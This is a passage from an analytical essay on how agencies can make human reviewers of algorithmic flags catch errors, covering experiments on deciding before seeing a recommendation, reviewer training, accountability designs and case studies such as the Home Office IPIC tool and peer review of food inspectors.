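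A second reply is that reviewers have other jobs besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles, including protecting the dignity of the person affected and giving her someone who can justify the decision. A claimant may reasonably want to explain herself to Marta even if Marta is no more accurate than the system. Green's evidence about accuracy doesn't address that interest. But this argument supports only a fairly demanding kind of review, because a reviewer who never speaks to the claimant or opens her letter doesn't give her a chance to explain herself.

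Weak rules can also give people something to enforce. The Uber drivers won on appeal because the law already required human involvement to be more than a gesture. They would have had no such claim if the Netherlands had waited for a better system of prior approval. But they had to sue and then appeal to find out what Uber's reviewers had done, and most people who lose an account or a benefit will not do that. Green's proposal is aimed at governments, so it would not have covered Uber.

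The hardest problem for prior approval seems to me^

 to be that it tests a review process before the real caseload arrives. An agency might show that caseworkers catch most false flags when they have ten minutes per file, win approval, and then cut the time to two minutes after a hiring freeze. The original evidence would say little about the new arrangement, so approval would have to lapse when working conditions change.

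## Training reviewers and ordering their work

Ben Green proposes requiring agencies to prove that their reviewers catch errors. An agency would first need to know what makes reviewers better at catching them. It could ask reviewers to make a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, train them differently, change the question on the form, or give them fewer files. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but mostly on members of the public doing short online tasks.

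### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared six formats. They paid 1,156 people to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be rearrested, and 732 people to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Each person saw 40 past cases with known outcomes. The researchers scored each estimate as

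1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.75.

| What participants saw | Bail | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The case and the algorithm's score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The same, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The case, then the score after a first estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
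| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the score. Explaining the score or filling it in as the default answer did not produce significantly different results from simply showing it.

The advantage was small, and part of it came from practice. In the bail task, participants' first estimates already averaged 0.772 before they saw the defendant's score, apparently because they had learned from the scores on earlier cases.

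Deciding first also made the score's influence more even between Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, their estimates moved about half of the way towards it for Black defendants and an eighth of the way for white defendants. That gap was about four fifths smaller among people who decided first. This suggests that deciding first might restrain a reviewer like Petra, who follows a flag when it fits her prejudices, though it would not remove a prejudice from her first estimate.

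Participants had almost no information that the algorithm lacked, so they mostly did better by agreeing with it more. The experiment therefore can't show whether deciding first helps reviewers keep using what they know about a specific case. No format reliably helped people follow the good scores more than the bad ones.

Cognitive forcing is a design step that interrupts people before they can accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a substitute for it. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The table shows how often participants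 picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly on the meals the AI got wrong, but people without AI still did much better on them. Forcing made almost no difference overall, and the averages imply that it cut correct answers from about 72 to 67 percent on the meals the AI got right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

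The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may help as much as deciding first. A one-minute pause helped Liu's judges about as much as writing reasons. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An agency that lets its staff choose the screen they prefer could therefore end up with a worse one. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can add to mental load and reduce performance.

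Newer results are mixed. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people solved brain teasers. Those who tried alone before using ChatGPT did better than those who had it from the start or never had it. They also sent it more prompts, which suggests that they were not just copying its answer. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Assessing a patient's risk is closer to a caseworker's job than solving a brain teaser, so this result deserves more weight than the experiment's size alone would suggest.

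### How a first judgement can help or harm

The toy model of coherence-based reasoning, in which the reviewer's reading of the evidence shifts to fit her leaning, shows why deciding before seeing the flag might work. A caseworker who read the benefit file without the flag reached a total of about +1.6 in favour of paying. If she then sees the flag, which counts for −0.2, she will still pay. If she had seen it at the start, it would have turned all the evidence against the claimant.

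But she would be just as hard to persuade if her first reading were wrong. If she overlooked a recent tenancy agreement with two names on it, for example, she would weigh a correct flag against the same +1.6 and might dismiss it as one of the system's usual mistakes.

According to research summarised in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their initial judgement. A reviewer who has made a large mistake may therefore find the correct recommendation especially unconvincing. But the paper also mentions clinicians who moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they had strongly disagreed with it.

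Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied how the order of work affected 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional reading before they saw the AI's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. Recording the first reading did not slow them down, so the main drawback was that they agreed less often with the AI when it was right.

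Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's result should help most when they have facts the system lacks or read the records well. It should help least when the system is accurate and the reviewers would do poorly alone.

An agency could also show the recommendation only when the reviewer is likely to need it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, re-examined the bail estimates from the 2019 experiment. In 36 percent of them, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. In about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's estimate worse.

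The researchers trained a second model to predict when the algorithm would beat a person's first estimate, then ran a new experiment in which 1,096 people made first estimates. People who then always saw the algorithm's score averaged 0.770 on the same scale as before. Those who saw it only when the second model recommended showing it, which was in 37 percent of cases, averaged 0.781. When the score differed from their own estimate, people in this selective group adopted the exact score 74 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for those who always saw it. The selective group gave high-risk estimates to fewer harmless defendants, but also to fewer of those who went on to miss court or be rearrested.

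This would be harder in a benefits office, because the second model receives the reviewer's estimate but not the landlord's letter. If Marta has phoned the landlord and put the chance of fraud at 5 percent, the model may treat the large gap between her estimate and the system's 87 percent as a sign that she needs help.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Cognitive forcing delays the recommendation, but the system still produces one and explains it. Tim Miller objects to this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against several possible answers and leaves the person to decide among them. In his example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer rules out unlikely conditions and lists the evidence for and against each remaining one.

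A benefits system built this way might list three possibilities: a partner lives in the flat, a relative stayed there for a while, or the register is out of date. It would not display "likely fraud: stop payment". It could show the register entry under the first possibility and the date of the entry's last update under the third. Owen would find it harder to copy his reasons from this screen, because every answer would have something against it. But the system's designer would still choose which possibilities appear, and the landlord's letter would be missing unless Owen added it.

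*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with some of these features at a Norwegian hospital. An AI system estimated infants' risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos. Clinicians saw its prediction only after they had decided on treatment, and a simple graph let them compare it with their own assessment. They came to trust the system without a detailed explanation of how it worked.

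The study covered nine infants and three clinicians, and it did not measure whether decisions improved. The system still gave a single risk estimate, so its design was only partly evaluative. The approach takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and Sporsem and colleagues consider it less suitable for quick, low-stakes decisions. A benefits office makes quick decisions with high stakes for the claimant, so it would have to give reviewers more time to use this approach.

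### Training with warnings and errors

The simplest training tells reviewers about bias and asks them to watch for it in themselves, but there is little reason to expect this to work. *Forensic Clinicians' Understanding of Bias* found that nearly all the clinicians it surveyed believed introspection was effective against bias, although researchers know it is not. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends outside structure instead, such as controlling the order in which an expert sees information.

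A warning about the system may do more than a warning about the reviewer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave systematically wrong advice on some of the samples. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed its errors less than those told that it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning about AI errors and biases also helped in a second experiment.

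In a third experiment, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone, even though the task was easy and the AI's mistakes were noticeable. A notice on a caseworker's screen costs almost nothing, but an agency should not count on it to offset the effect of incorrect flags.

Training can also expose reviewers to the system's failures. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who supervised a simulated industrial process with the help of an automated fault-finder. Some received wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that wrong diagnoses were possible. Those who had experienced failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The group was small, and supervising machinery is very different from reviewing a claim. Vicente and Matute point out that seeing a system fail early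 can also make people too reluctant to use it.

Telling reviewers how their own decisions turned out can make their estimates worse, as it did in the bail and loan experiment. A defendant with a 30 percent risk either gets into trouble or does not, so each result looks as if the right answer had been 0 or 100 percent. Many participants started giving extreme estimates after their first result. Feedback on a single override could mislead a judge in the same way, because a released defendant's arrest does not prove that releasing him was a mistake.

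Planted errors avoid this problem, because the trainer knows what the evidence supports. Airports use them in X-ray screening, where software inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags and then shows the screener whether she caught the fake. A benefits agency could add invented, wrongly flagged claims to a caseworker's pile, each with a document that disproves the flag. If she got one wrong, she would learn which document she had missed, and nobody would lose a payment.

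Planted files would also show whether the office as a whole catches errors, but they would be a less reliable measure of any one person. If Owen saw 20 false flags and caught 10, his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Invented files must also look real, or caseworkers will learn to recognise the tests. The comparison with airport screening is limited, because a caseworker often has to ask someone for the missing fact rather than look for an object in a picture.

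### Keeping the skill to disagree

Training fades if reviewers see a recommendation in every case. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who always saw the algorithm's risk score learned to imitate it, even in their first estimates. The algorithm never predicted zero risk, and these people almost stopped predicting it too. People who never saw a score predicted zero about 10 percent of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did, so constant advice had suppressed a prediction that people made well. Those who saw the score only when a second model recommended showing it continued to predict zero.

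People can also learn a system's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it stopped advising them. So a caseworker who spends one day a month without the flag may repeat what she learned from it on the other days. She would probably gain more from practice files with known answers.

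### Why people average when they should override

Even a reviewer who has found the crucial fact may not use it fully. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with roughly the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

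Suppose the system gives each of two claims an 80 percent chance of fraud. In the first, the caseworker has only the records, which the system weighs better than she does, and she would have guessed 40 percent. In the second, the landlord has convinced her that the chance is 5 percent.

| | System | Caseworker | Equal average | Best estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same records only | 80% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
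| Landlord explains the second adult | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 5% |

The caseworker should follow the system completely in the first case and ignore its number in the second, so no fixed weight works for both. If the agency stops payments at 40 percent, averaging will end the second claimant's benefit even though the caseworker has nearly disproved the flag.

In an online experiment where people predicted demand for 20 products, this habit raised prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. Telling people which facts the algorithm used cut the error by 25 percent, because they could better tell when they knew something it hadn't used. In a further experiment, having people use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm cut the error by 34 percent.

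*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, supports the same approach. Predictions were more accurate when the researchers asked people only how much their private information should change the forecast than when they asked them for a whole forecast. People handle the ordinary data inconsistently, so it is better not to ask them to weigh it again.

A reviewer who weighs the evidence again can also count it twice. Suppose one claim in five is fraudulent, and a claimant's three recent moves triple the odds of fraud from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43 percent. The system and the caseworker each reach this figure from the same moves. If the caseworker treats the system's figure as separate confirmation, she triples the odds again to 9:4, or 69 percent, although she has no new evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI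 Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect.

Experienced professionals make this mistake too. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study of radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. Dividing cases this way is harder to justify for benefits, where someone has to open the file to find out whether it contains a letter.

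These findings conflict with the case for deciding first. A reviewer asked to adjust the system's score sees it from the start, while one who decides first sees it only afterward. An agency could compromise by asking the reviewer to list the relevant facts before she sees the score, and then to say how far the facts missing from the system's data should move it. This combination is plausible, but neither set of experiments tested it.

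### Time and caseload

Every remedy so far takes time, and we have little direct evidence of how much time reviewers need. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites a study by Snyder and colleagues that found people rely on algorithms more when they have to decide quickly. That is consistent with the behavior of the hurried screeners of health projects, who mostly followed GPT-4, but it doesn't show how many files a caseworker can judge properly in a day.

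Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors the AI was prone to and focus on borderline marks.

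An agency with too few staff might do the same, but its reviewers would then miss any error that nobody had expected. If a reviewer only glances at a claimant's file because the system usually handles such cases well, the claimant has not had individual judgement, even if the office catches more errors overall. The workshops recorded what participants thought of the task and did not test which strategy caught the most errors.

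### One file through a better procedure

Suppose Owen gets the benefit file again, in an office that has adopted the steps with some support. The screen hides the flag, but that alone achieves little if the agency reviews only flagged claims, because Owen would know that every file he gets was flagged. The office therefore mixes in an equal number of unflagged claims.

Owen reads the file, including the letter, and writes down the evidence for and against a second adult living in the flat. He still thinks three moves look evasive. He provisionally decides to stop the payment, but he also has to name on the form the fact that would change his mind, and he writes "if the brother has left". He rings the landlord, who confirms that he has. Owen also checks the tenancy agreement.

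The screen shows the score of 0.87 only after this, along with the register entry, deposits and moves it is based on. It then prompts Owen to enter anything he knows that is not on the list and how far that should change the score. He enters the landlord's account, asks the claimant about the deposits and lets the payments continue.

| Step | Support | Laboratory evidence only? |
| --- | --- | --- |
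| Provisional answer before the flag | Green and Chen; Buçinca and colleagues | Yes, with mixed results |
| Written case for both answers | Liu's judges, who decided invented cases | Yes, with mixed results |
| Search for facts the system lacks | Trade-credit and small-business lenders | No, though neither study tested phone calls |
| List of the facts behind the score | Demand forecasts; microloan evaluators | No |
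| Adjustment for missing facts only | Demand forecasts | Yes |
| Planted files with feedback | Airport practice | No direct test with caseworkers |

If each file takes ten minutes for the first reading, ten for enquiries and four for the second look, the agency's 500 flagged files take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. Reading 500 unflagged files adds about 83 hours. Those files would probably include two or three of the frauds the system missed, and reading them would give Owen a better idea of how often honest tenants move.

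The procedure can't force Owen to ring the landlord or listen to him. He could skip the call, keep his provisional answer and enter "frequent moves" as the fact the system lacks. But the moves are already on the list behind the score, so anyone who compares the two entries can see he added nothing.

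## Holding reviewers to account

Owen's entries on the new form are a safeguard only if somebody reads them and he knows they will. Agencies often respond to weak review by making staff answer for more of what they do. This can backfire by encouraging staff to follow the system's recommendation, since that is often the easiest decision to defend.

### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

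The Home Office, the British ministry in charge of immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules to immigration records and suggests which action officials should consider next, and for whom. An official accepts or rejects each suggestion. Privacy International, a campaign group, says in *Automating the hostile environment* that it spent a year making freedom of information requests before it received any documents about the tool.

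The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to training manuals among those documents, rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one. Officials have to explain a rejection, partly by ticking boxes, but they can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, by clicking a button and confirming that the case is up to date on other systems.

The Home Office gave its own account of IPIC when someone else asked for the manuals and complained to the data protection regulator, the ICO. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, which staff must still enter in the main casework system. The Home Office also says that IPIC only helps decide which case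 to work on next and never recommends whether to grant an application or bail.

The ICO accepted this account when it ruled that the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, but it was not deciding whether officials review cases properly. In the statements quoted in the notice, the Home Office does not dispute the difference in paperwork. The difference therefore seems to be real, though the redactions make it hard to tell how much work a rejection involves.

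The Home Office also checks random samples of IPIC's data and rules once a year. This might reveal an outdated record or a badly written rule, but it would not show whether officials had accepted recommendations they should have rejected.

In August 2025 Privacy International submitted its objections to the ICO in a 94-page complaint, according to Computer Weekly. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* also covers a second tool, used in electronic monitoring. It argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so some decisions may legally count as solely automated. The group had reported no ruling by May 2026.

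### How an uneven burden changes the choice

Extra paperwork for rejections can discourage an official from looking at the case at all. Under the rule used earlier for explanations, a reviewer checks a recommendation if the chance that it is wrong (p) times the minutes she would spend to prevent an error (B) exceeds the minutes a check takes (c). Suppose that rejecting also takes r minutes longer than accepting. She expects to spend that time only if the check finds an error, so she now checks if

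p × (B − r) > c

For example, suppose a caseworker thinks a flag has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, would spend an hour to prevent an error, and needs four minutes to check. If a rejection requires no extra paperwork, she is willing to spend six minutes checking, so she checks. If a rejection means 25 minutes of typing and answering her manager's questions, she is willing to spend only three and a half minutes checking, so she accepts the flag without opening the file. A busier colleague who would spend only 45 minutes to prevent an error stops checking once a rejection takes five extra minutes.

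Spatola (2026) similarly argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that when officials have productivity targets and little time, deferring to the system becomes a rational choice, because they expect to lose more than they gain by questioning it. He concludes that officials must be able to use their right to override the system in practice, as well as hold it formally.

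Asking reviewers to explain their rejections can show the system's designers where a rule goes wrong. An uneven burden can also protect people if it falls on the decision that could hurt them. California's law on medical reviewers does this by restricting only denials. But when IPIC recommends enforcement action, the burden falls on the official who wants to leave the person alone.

The Home Office could remove the difference by requiring a reason for every decision. But officials with a long queue would probably paste the same paragraph into most files. A better rule might be to ask officials for one fact from the file, whichever button they press, and to check some of those facts later.

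### Answering for the process or the outcome

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose view they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

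People tend to shift their views towards what they know their audience wants to hear, but once they have committed to a position, they tend to look for arguments to defend it. An explanation box that appears only after an official presses "reject" comes too late to shape her first opinion, and she already knows from the recommendation which outcome her employer's system favours.

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish process accountability, which means having to justify how one reached a decision, from outcome accountability, which means answering for its results. In a benefits office, a manager concerned with process would ask Marta what she checked before she let the payments continue, while one concerned with outcomes would ask whether the claimant turned out to be a fraudster.

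Outcome accountability can make agreeing with the system the safe choice, because often only one kind of error comes to light. If Marta overrides a flag and the claimant is later convicted of fraud, everyone knows who let the payments continue. If Owen follows a wrong flag, the claimant may simply give up, and even if she wins an appeal, he can cite the score as his reason. The two may decide equally well on average, but Marta takes a much greater personal risk.

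Early experiments favoured process accountability. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) found that people were less likely to keep investing in a failing choice if they expected others to judge how they decided. In a much larger experiment, reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. This time, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability did help people share useful knowledge with others.

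Events eventually showed whether the forecasters were right, whichever answer they gave. Caseworkers rarely have that advantage. An agency could come closer to it by planting files whose right answers are already known. For ordinary files, the errors that come to light are a biased sample, so it seems safer to ask reviewers how they reached their decisions.

### Pilots and automated warnings

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the aid. Making students answer for other parts of the task, such as their response time, did not reduce these errors.

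What reviewers are held accountable for matters at least as much as whether they are held accountable at all. A benefits office that judges caseworkers by the number of files they close gives them no reason to check a flag, and probably discourages them from doing so.

Professionals were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots.

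This does not prove that a sense of accountability caused the checking. A careful pilot may check her instruments and also report feeling accountable, without either causing the other. Managers also can't learn from it how to produce the feeling, because the experimenters tried and failed. Professional pilots may already have felt as accountable as an experiment could make them. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins finds surprisingly little research on how accountability works when people deal with automation rather than with each other.

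Mosier and her colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" warning signs that had not been there. A reviewer who is asked afterwards to describe her process could give a similarly sincere but inaccurate answer. Her manager would do better to check what she recorded at the time, such as a call to the landlord.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans who were refused benefits. For nearly 15 years, it sent a random 5 percent of its judges' draft decisions to a team of staff lawyers for quality review. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the decision before the board issued it. One aim was to reduce the number of decisions that a higher court overturned.

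Quality review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the board, even though it looks like a strong form of accountability. The judges did not choose which drafts the team read, the reviewers were experts, and their criticism arrived while it could still change the result. David Ames, Cassandra Handan-Nader, Daniel Ho and David Marcus reported the finding in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020). Because drafts were selected at random, they could fairly compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions. They used nearly 600,000 cases, enough to rule out more than a small benefit.

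Ames and his co-authors blame how the board used the results. It reported the share of reviewed decisions without an error as its accuracy rate, so each error the team found made the board look worse. The team applied a more forgiving standard than the court did. The board reported accuracy above 90 percent, while the court sent back most of the decisions that veterans appealed. Veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the two figures don't have to match, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the board and the court were looking for different things.

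Suppose the court would have found fault with 300 of 1,000 drafts if it had seen them all. If a team objects to only 60, at least 240 of the faulty drafts go uncorrected, even if every objection is sound and the judges act on all of them. The program could report 94 percent accuracy and still hardly change what happened on appeal.

If judges wrote all their decisions more carefully because the team might pick any of them, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would both have improved, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect. But the board's high reversal rate gives little reason to think that this happened on a large scale.

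### Peer review among food inspectors

Ho had better results with restaurant inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) describes a trial in which the health department randomly assigned half its food safety inspectors to more than four months of peer review. Pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together, recorded violations separately, and then discussed where they differed. The other half worked as usual.

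Inspectors looking at the same kitchen disagreed 60 percent of the time. The department used these disagreements to find the parts of the health code that staff read differently, discussed them in weekly meetings, and wrote guidance on them. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in the two groups carried out alone. Those in the peer review group found and scored 17 to 19 percent more violations, and their results seemed to vary less from one inspector to another. King County made peer review standard practice.

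This worked when the veterans' program did not because the second inspector saw the kitchen itself, whereas the board's lawyers checked a colleague's draft. Both inspectors also committed to their own findings before discussing them, so neither could simply approve what the other had written. They could discuss their disagreements without having an accuracy rate to protect. The whole peer review group could learn from a disagreement over one restaurant, while a memorandum about one veteran's case mainly helped with that case.

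Ho could not show that all the extra violations were correctly cited, and inspectors can agree and still be wrong. Ho's inspectors also had no recommendation from a computer. If two caseworkers discuss a benefit file after both have seen "likely fraud: stop payment", they may agree because of the flag. An agency that copied the method would have to hide the flag from at least one of them.

### Four ways to check reviewers

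Agencies can check reviewers' decisions in several ways. Each can reveal some errors that the others miss, and staff or managers can game all of them.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How people can game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override log | Who departs from recommendations, how often and in which cases | Whether each departure was right | Making a few token overrides or giving stock reasons |
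| Blind second decision on a random sample | Influence of the recommendation, and errors visible in the file | Facts that nobody put in the file | Keeping awkward cases out of the sample or leaking the recommendation |
| Supervisor approval | Weak reasoning in the cases she sees | Errors in cases that never reach her | Signing in bulk or proposing only what she is likely to approve |
| Appeals | Errors that the affected person can show, often with new facts | Errors that nobody contests | Making appeals difficult or settling strong cases quietly |

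A log takes little effort to keep because the software can record it automatically. But if it includes reasons only for rejections, an auditor can't use it to find out why an official accepted 300 recommendations in a row.

A blind second decision gives better evidence of deference. Suppose an agency draws 200 flagged claims at random, removes the flag and the first decision, and gives each file to another caseworker. If the first caseworkers stopped payment in 90 percent of the claims and the second ones in 70 percent, the flag probably accounts for much of the difference, provided that the two groups are similar and the second takes the exercise seriously. Disagreement over individual files is much weaker evidence, because King County's inspectors often disagreed with each other when no flag was involved.

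The agency also has to decide what to do with Marta's notes. If it leaves her record of the phone call in the file, the second caseworker can guess what Marta decided. If it removes the record, the second caseworker has to decide without the most important fact. The agency could keep the landlord's answer but remove Marta's comments on it.

A random sample also has to include every kind of decision. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Britain's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration examined the Home Office's effort to clear its backlog of asylum claims in 2023. The Home Office had counted withdrawn claims as outcomes, and they made up 22 percent of all decisions since June 2022. Only one withdrawn claim had gone through formal quality assurance. The inspector also found that the Home Office had sacrificed routine checks of interviews and decisions in order to increase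 output. Even a perfect check of the other 78 percent of decisions would not have found any claims that officials had wrongly treated as withdrawn.

Supervisor approval works best if supervisors see both acceptances and overrides, as they did in Allegheny County. If an agency sends them only the overrides, reviewers learn that they can avoid a conversation with their supervisor by agreeing with the system.

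Of the four methods, only appeals give a say to the affected person, who can present the landlord's letter even after everyone in the office has ignored it. But as with the insurance denials, successful appeals do not show how many errors went unchallenged. Governments can also restrict appeals, as Britain did in the Immigration Act 2014, which removed many rights of appeal to a tribunal and left people to ask for an administrative review, in which another Home Office official looks at the decision.

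### When the reviewer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

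One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a control-room light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and they received much of the blame even though the control panel had given them poor information.

A reviewer can be in the same position if she signs decisions without the time, information or authority to change them. The Dutch official who found that €200 was missing could not set a bill proportionate to that amount. Disciplining her for the result would have left the rule in place, and her colleagues would have learned to keep better notes to defend themselves.

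British border officers had the knowledge to correct watchlist errors but no way to do it after the Home Office replaced its border watchlist system with one called Helios in October 2024. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Under Helios, only the owners of the original records could change them, and officers had no proper way to report an error, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. Managers also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

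In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer help. The Home Office did not introduce a temporary reporting form until October 2025. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and around 5,000 incorrect records had been removed. Incorrect records had led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks. An officer who stopped someone because of a false entry might look careless in the log of a single case, but her employer had made the error hard to fix.

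The ICO reprimanded the Home Office rather than the officers. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* reports that the ICO found breaches of the legal duty to keep personal data accurate. The Home Office seems the right target, because it chose the system, wrote the instructions and could have delayed the launch. The same argument supports Green's proposal to make agencies justify their human review before they adopt an algorithm.

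Staff turnover is another reason to focus on the institution. EIN, a British immigration law information service, reports that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2 percent. They had typically been in the job for about 11 months. By the time an appeal reveals a pattern of errors, the official who made them may have left, and the replacement will have the same caseload and software.

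If only the institution answers for errors, reviewers may have less reason to look for them. The pilots who felt personally accountable were the ones who checked. Some failures are also individual, and the two officials who misled others about Robodebt were not crumple zones. A reasonable division is to hold reviewers responsible for what they had the time and power to do, such as opening the letter, and the institution responsible for giving them that time and power.

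Institutions can also avoid accountability. ICIBI's *An inspection of administrative reviews* describes how the Home Office accepted recommendations from the chief inspector, but its managers then repeatedly extended the deadlines over months and years. The inspector calls this a "green light" to delay unwelcome recommendations until they are no longer relevant and the department can abandon them.

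Regulators do not always enforce the rules strictly either. The ICO received nearly 40,000 complaints in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*. Over six years it received more than 220,000 and issued fewer than seven fines a year on average, or less than one for every 5,000 complaints. Two campaign groups threatened legal action over its new procedure, saying that the ICO merely keeps complaints about low or moderate harm on file. The ICO replied that its initial screening legally counts as an investigation.

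Fines are only one possible response to a complaint, and many complaints may not deserve one. But a regulator that acts mainly on complaints will tend to miss people who never learned that a system had flagged them. An outside inspector would not have to wait for those people to complain if it had the power to draw case files at random and have them decided again with the system's recommendations hidden.
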